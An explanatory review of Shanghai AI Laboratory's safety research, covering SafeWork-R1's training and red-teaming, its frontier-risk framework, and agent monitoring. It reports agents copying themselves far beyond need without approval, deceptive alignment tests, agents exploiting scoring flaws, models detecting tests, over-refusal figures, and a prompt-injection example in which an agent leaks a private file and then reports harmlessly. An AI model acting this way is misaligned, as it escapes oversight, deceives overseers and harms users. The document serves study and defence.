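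- The value verifier labels an answer good or bad. When a request is malicious, an answer counts as good only if it also steers the conversation towards something constructive.
- The knowledge verifier rewards answers that are both correct and confident. If the model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, the verifier treats even the correct one as a lucky guess and marks it down.

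### Four stages of training

The team first trained the model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, many generated by stronger models. They kept examples whose answers they could confirm and removed repetitive or incoherent steps.

The team then used reinforcement learning, first on general ability alone and then on safety, values and general ability together. They chose this order because they had seen models lose their safety training when training moved on to harder material. They also expected a more capable model to understand risky requests better. The reward was a weighted sum of four parts, for attention to the image, helpfulness, format and the task itself. The verifiers contributed to the task part.

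The third stage favoured shorter reasoning. Reasoning models often write sensitive material while thinking about a harmful request, even when the final answer is safe, so less text gives fewer chances to go wrong. For each general question, the method sorts the sampled answers by length and splits them into two halves. It then adjusts each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward:

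shorter half: + (α/2) × average reward of the longer half

longer half: − (α/2) × the answer's own reward.

The team set α to 0.05, so the method favors shorter answers among equally correct ones but still favors a long right answer over a short wrong one. Suppose there are two short and two long answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring a separate length penalty in the reward. If all four are right, their advantages start at 0, and the method moves the short ones to +0.025 and the long ones to −0.025. If only the long answers are right, they end at +0.475 and the short ones at −0.475.

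In the last stage, the model learned to search the web, read pages and state its confidence. The training maximised accuracy while aiming for a target level of reliability. Reliability meant how well the model's stated confidence matched whether its answers were correct, and it was given more weight in training whenever it fell below the target. On four sets of research questions, the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43% to 8%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 43%.

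### Results against the base model

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful requests with images) | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench (requests whose safety depends on the scene) | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO (text and image harmless apart, unsafe together) | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest (harmless prompts accepted) | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES (values, in Chinese) | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| MMMU (expert questions with images) | 67.2 | 70.9 |
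| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

SafeWork-R1's reported average improvements are 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on seven general tests. These must be relative gains, because the safety gain can't average 46 points when only SIUO rose by more than 27. Averaging the relative gains on the five safety and value tests above and a sixth, M³oralBench, gives about 48%, close to the published figure. SIUO accounts for nearly half of that average because its starting score was so low.

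In general capability, the average over five reasoning tests rose by 7.7 points, from 61.2% to 68.9%, but the IF-Eval score fell by 11.4 points. That fall is larger than the reasoning gain and means the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions, although the authors describe it as "no significant drop".

SafeWork-R1's scores on the four main safety tests rose by 25.8 points on average. Combined with its results on the same five tests, this means the model moved at about 73 degrees. It also ended well above the 45-degree line, where Sun and colleagues warn of stalled innovation. The angle therefore means little, since neither result is a reason to fault the model.

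Unlike the defences against multi-turn jailbreaks, this training reduced over-refusal. SafeWork-R1 fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8.8% for the base model. However, the test counts partial refusals as acceptances, and SafeWork-R1 adds more warnings, according to the paper.

The team red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its weaknesses, with about 30 fixed jailbreaks, automated attacks and multi-turn methods modelled partly on ActorAttack. The share of harmless responses rose from 79.4% for the base model to 95.4% for SafeWork-R1 in single-turn attacks, and from 60.6% to 90.2% in multi-turn ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 95.7% and 81.0%. SafeWork-R1's largest gain, from 39.1% to 88.5%, was against multi-turn attacks that exploit gaps in what safety training covers. This fits Ren and colleagues' argument that safety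 training is too narrow.

The judge was the laboratory's own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to give answers that the judge wrongly rates as safe. The researchers read some of the conversations and found answers with harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful, so the 90.2% is probably too high.

### Peaks at "Wait" and "Remember"

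The laboratory also says that SafeWork-R1 has an "intrinsic safety mindset" and sometimes has "safety aha moments". In one example, a user asks how to improve balance while snowboarding and attaches a picture of a trick in a city. The model answers the question and also warns about urban snowboarding. *SafeKey* had already used the phrase "aha moment" for safety reasoning in May 2025.

The evidence comes from a method that Liu helped develop. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, a NeurIPS paper on which Qian and Liu share first authorship, followed models as they solved mathematics problems. At each token they estimated the mutual information between the model's representation and that of the correct answer, that is, how much one tells about the other. They used the same distance-based substitute as in the pre-training study. A peak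 is a value above

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. If the middle half of the values runs from 1.0 to 1.2, anything above 1.5 is a peak.

In six reasoning models, peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of the steps. They often fell on words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", and were weaker in models without special training in reasoning. The paper also proves a bound on the error rate,

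error ≤ ½ × (H − I),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer in bits and I is the total information about it in all the representations. If H is 2 bits and I is 1.6, the error is at most 20%. But the proof assumes the best possible guess from the representations, which the model may not make. A peak also adds to I only if it brings information that earlier steps lacked, and the experiments measured each step separately.

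Qian and colleagues found stronger evidence by preventing the models from writing these words. Mathematics scores fell considerably, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so equally common words would have been a fairer comparison. Performance sometimes recovered as the researchers blocked more words, apparently because a model that can't write "Wait" may write "But wait".

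Other researchers describe a more mixed role for these words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) finds that they can trap a model in redundant checking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before a jump in the model's probability for its answer from one that comes after, when the model is only checking or restating a result it already has.

For SafeWork-R1, the team replaced the correct mathematics answer with a safe reference answer that GPT-4o wrote and the safety verifier approved. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the peaks now fell on words such as "Remember", "Avoid" and "Legal". Training for shorter reasoning made these words more frequent at the peaks and words like "However" less frequent.

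This shows that the model's representations at those words have more in common with safe answers. Some of the similarity may come from shared vocabulary, since a safe answer is also likely to contain "avoid". The team didn't block the safety words to see whether the answers became less safe, so the peaks may accompany safe behaviour without causing it. The peaks also can't establish the model's motive, because a model that has learned that warnings earn rewards could produce the same peaks as one that in some sense cares about the user.

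### Evidence beyond one model

The laboratory applied its method to three more models, with similar results. The version built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the most informative because that model could already reason at length, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to learn to, which probably explains much of its gain on competition problems. With the DeepSeek model, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 21.8% to 0.5%. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 67.1% to 74.2%, while its scores on two other tests fell by about a point.

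So safety and capability can rise together in one training programme. This doesn't show that either raises the other, because the programme trained general ability directly. The missing comparison is the same training without the safety data, which would show how much the safety data reduced general ability, if at all.

Other research suggests that safety training's effect on reasoning depends on the method. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports that a different form of safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning average from 52.2% to 57.2%. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), one method cut the reasoning average of Qwen3-8B from 81.3% to 61.4%, while two others kept it at around 80%. These results don't fit a general law, which would have to hold for all of these methods. Shanghai AI Lab released SafeWork-R1 under an open licence, so outsiders can test it, but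 independent tests are hard to find.

The laboratory's later work, which does not list Liu as a contributor, uses other methods. *Safin-1* (2026) introduces a family of models that store safety training in a separate "Safety State", which developers can attach without changing the rest of the model. The Safety State reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by 42.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model and 52.3% in a 35-billion-parameter one. *Safin-1* calls this approach "safety from within", but anyone who has the model's files can detach the Safety State.

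*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Sun and colleagues' procedure. The system repeatedly attacks a model, retrains it on the attacks that worked, and accepts the new version only if safety has improved, instruction following has held up and over-refusal has stayed within a limit. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack left out of training, fell from 86% to 31%. The rule doesn't require capability to rise, so an accepted update could move straight up on the laboratory's graph.

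## The frontier-risk framework, its two reports and the turn to agents, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, the month it presented SafeWork-R1, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report on its tests of how dangerous other developers' models might be. The tests apply the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance.

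The laboratory signed the July report collectively. Liu lists that report and its 2026 successor, version 1.5, as projects, but does not list the framework. Liu is the first of 21 authors on version 1.5 and co-led it with Yi Yu and Jie Zhang.

### Lines and zones

The framework sorts risks into four categories: misuse by people, accidents, loss of control over an AI system, and systemic risks that arise when many systems interact. The July tests covered all of these except accidents.

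For each risk, the analysts describe a scenario in three parts. The deployment environment is the setting the model runs in, including who oversees it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. All three matter because the same chemistry knowledge is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and retrain than in one behind a company's filters.

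The framework adopts the red lines (intolerable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings) of the AI-45° Law. Yang and colleagues had proposed adding the yellow line to company policies such as Anthropic's, so that models below it would need only basic testing and models above it would need much stricter checks.

The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely if they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

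The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It keeps the coloured lines and has six stages, from identifying risks to governing the whole process, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document by Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI.

### From a scenario to a zone: self-replication

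To test self-replication, the laboratory put each model in charge of an overloaded service on a small cluster of computers. The agent had to check the service, work out which program it was running in, start more copies and see whether the service recovered. In one run, an agent went from one copy to two, waited 30 seconds, saw no improvement and went to three. It used only its default permissions, and no person approved the change.

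In the framework's terms, the environment is a computing cluster where software can start programs unsupervised, the threat source is the agent, and the capability is planning and using tools over many steps. Larger models had more of that capability. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 replicated itself in none of its runs at 7 billion parameters, in 40% at 32 billion and in 100% at 72 billion.

The number of copies some models made is more worrying than the copying itself, since adding one or two is a normal response to an overloaded service. Qwen-2.5-72B made far more than the task required in every run, and Qwen models typically made ten or more. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task every time without making more copies than needed.

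The laboratory then proposed a yellow line at a safety score of 0.4. Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B scored below it and fell in the yellow zone, while most Llama and Claude models stayed above it. The red line would be unauthorised replication that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure. A small sandbox can't test for that, and the laboratory wants infrastructure engineers and security experts to make the final judgement.

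The scenario skips the hardest part of real self-replication, because the agent starts with access to the cluster. The proprietary models also didn't have to copy their own parameters, which stayed on their developers' servers. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark tests more of the process. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models of late 2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

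### The verdicts of July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas and concluded that none had crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some yellow |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some yellow |
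| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The laboratory wrote that "all recent frontier AI models" were in the green or yellow zone, but it had not tested all of them. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger models in those families, which could have crossed red lines that the smaller models did not.

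The verdict on uncontrolled AI research is based on a test for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The test did not measure whether a model could carry out AI research unaided. For self-replication, the laboratory's summary puts only "certain reasoning models" in the yellow zone. But Qwen-2.5-72B is not a reasoning model, and switching off reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its rate of excessive copying from 80% to 100%.

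In the persuasion test, a model tries to change the opinion of a person or another model through dialogue, and a significant shift counts as success. The laboratory is most concerned about shifts that a model achieves by unfair or hidden means, but a sound argument can produce the same shift as a manipulative one. So the yellow verdict shows that most of these models were persuasive, but not how often they were manipulative.

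### Why the biology and chemistry verdict was uncertain

The laboratory tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Human experts had scored 60.5%, and every model did better, from 71.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 87.7% for o4-mini. On the chemistry version, the models scored between 53.2% and 79.4%, compared with 43.3% for experts, though that expert figure comes from only two people, who worked without reference materials.

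Making a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as the knowledge an exam tests. Tests of laboratory work are somewhat closer to that task. On a test of finding errors in biological protocols, o4-mini scored 45.1% and human experts scored 38.4%. On another test of protocols, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%, just below the human score of 79.0%.

Dangerous knowledge matters less if a model refuses to share it, but refusal rates varied widely between models. On one set of dangerous biology requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% and DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8%. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 93.9% of one set of chemistry requests but 29.5% of another. Only one of the 18 models refused more than half of the second set.

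The laboratory combined knowledge and refusals in biology into a single safety score:

score = ¼ × [(1 − WMDP accuracy) + (1 − toxicity accuracy) + refusal rate 1 + refusal rate 2],

where toxicity accuracy measures how well a model predicts which proteins are toxic, and the two refusal rates come from different sets of harmful requests. For o4-mini this gives

¼ × (0.123 + 0.090 + 1.000 + 0.748) = 0.49,

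and for the small Llama model

¼ × (0.284 + 0.520 + 1.000 + 0.740) = 0.64.

The two models refuse almost equally often, so Llama scores higher because it has less hazardous knowledge. The laboratory found it concerning that the most capable models often had lower safety scores, but this is partly a result of the formula. The laboratory's separate plot of hazardous knowledge against refusals is more useful. It shows no clear relation between the two, and the laboratory suggests they may be independent. If so, developers can train a model that has this knowledge to refuse.

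Other developers were similarly unsure about biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons.

### Version 1.5

Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the analysis in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and several Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. They revised five of the seven areas and left out collusion and the biological and chemical risks. Leaving out biology and chemistry is odd, since they had the least certain verdict in 2025. The overview table no longer assigns each test to a zone, which makes the two reports hard to compare.

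The team expanded its simulated cyberattacks to 32 environments. In shorter hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderately hard tasks quickly but failed at those that required long planning. They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they rarely recovered from an error. As a defence, the team proposed having a red team repeatedly attack a system and a blue team repair it, and reports that this raised the success rate of the repairs.

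They found that newer reasoning models were considerably better than the previous generation at changing other models' opinions. They also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shift in opinion by 62.36% in the best case without reducing general ability. This training could protect an agent that deals with other agents, but it doesn't protect people from persuasion.

The deception result has the clearest practical consequence for developers, who may still have a problem after removing most of the flawed examples from their fine-tuning data. When 1% to 5% of the examples were flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Lowering that share improved honesty only slightly, but Liu and colleagues still consider keeping it as small as possible a necessary first step.

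The team added a scenario to the self-replication test in which the agent faces persistent threats of termination. The largest change was to uncontrolled AI research, where the team began to study agents that alter themselves as they work.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examines this problem. Shuai Shao and Qihan Ren are its first two authors, and Liu is the third of eleven. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that makes an agent behave worse in ways nobody intended, and they study changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

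An agent can learn a harmful shortcut from its memory even when every note in it is accurate. Suppose a customer-service agent saves notes on past conversations and their ratings, and many of the best ratings came after a refund. The agent concludes that refunds please customers and starts offering them to people who only asked about a delivery date, which harms the company.

Tools can go wrong in a similar way. An agent might write a script that shares files through a public link, use it safely to share a poster, and save it. If the agent later uses the same script to share a salary list, it leaks private data.

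The model's parameters do not change in either example. A developer who tested the model before release would have found nothing wrong, and safety training like that of SafeWork-R1 would still be in place. This is a strong argument for retesting agents after they have been in use for a while.

Liu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, reminding agents about safety in their instructions. The reminders gave only superficial protection, and agents continued to exploit flaws in how they were scored and to reuse unsafe tools. The team also followed agents built with OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Reading and absorbing other agents' posts did not seem to make them less safe.

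### AgentDoG

If instructions don't keep an agent safe, a separate model can check what it does. Liu leads AgentDoG, a project that takes this approach, and is the first author of both its 2026 reports, each written with dozens of colleagues.

AgentDoG examines an agent's trajectory, the full record of its instructions, its actions and the results its tools returned. An ordinary safety filter that reads only the final message can miss harm done in earlier steps. For example, an agent might open a web page that contains a hidden instruction, follow it by emailing a private file to a stranger, and then send its user a harmless-looking message saying that the research is finished.

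AgentDoG labels a trajectory safe or unsafe, and is also meant to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. In the example, the risk comes from the web page, the agent fails by obeying it, and the potential harm is a loss of privacy. These details are more useful to a developer than the label alone, because a malicious web page and a badly designed tool need different fixes.

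Liu is also the corresponding author of ATBench, a collection of agent trajectories for testing such checkers. A group that builds both a checker and its test may build the same blind spots into both. There was a similar overlap in SafeWork-R1, whose judge had also supplied its rewards. Trajectories from other groups and from agents in real use would make a stronger test.

Liu gave talks at Tencent, Alibaba and several universities in the spring of 2026, but published positions on frontier risk and agents only with co-authors.

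### How the thresholds compare

Some companies define intolerable harm in numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Shanghai red line for self-replication is "widespread and critical disruption", which has no numerical threshold, so two experts could disagree about whether the same power cut crosses it.

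This weakness is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They did not grade the Shanghai framework.

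By that standard, the yellow line for self-replication is unusually concrete, because anyone can check whether a score is below 0.4. But the laboratory chose 0.4 after seeing the results rather than deriving it from an estimate of harm. Stelling and colleagues want developers to base thresholds on a model of how a risk leads to damage. Such a model would explain why a score of 0.4 is dangerous and 0.5 is not.

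The bigger difference is that the company policies described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting the company's own development or deployment, while Shanghai AI Laboratory mostly judges models that belong to others. It can't make Alibaba or OpenAI suspend anything. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credited the laboratory with building on the best international practice, but also noted that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

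Controlled deployment is even harder for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thirteen of the 18 models tested in 2025 were open-weight. The framework's yellow-zone measures include checking users' identities and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can't do either once the parameters are public. For these models they recommend a lower threshold and a staged release, and they would judge each model by what a well-equipped attacker could get it to do by fine-tuning it.

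At least one company, Z.AI, has tried this. It let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened access more widely, and published the parameters only after its safety evaluations. This partly answers the complaint that Chinese developers ignore such frameworks, though the account comes from a document Z.AI co-wrote.

### Since the 2025 verdicts

The July 2025 verdicts apply to models that developers have since replaced. Late that year, AISI reported that the best models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that models had begun to complete hacking tasks that usually require ten years of experience. Both findings concern abilities on which the green and yellow verdicts depended, though neither shows that a model crossed one of the Shanghai framework's lines.

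Agents have advanced quickly too. Version 1.5 cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

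Concordia AI now runs its own monitoring platform, separate from the two Shanghai reports. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

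Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A green rating from a sandbox test is weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested.
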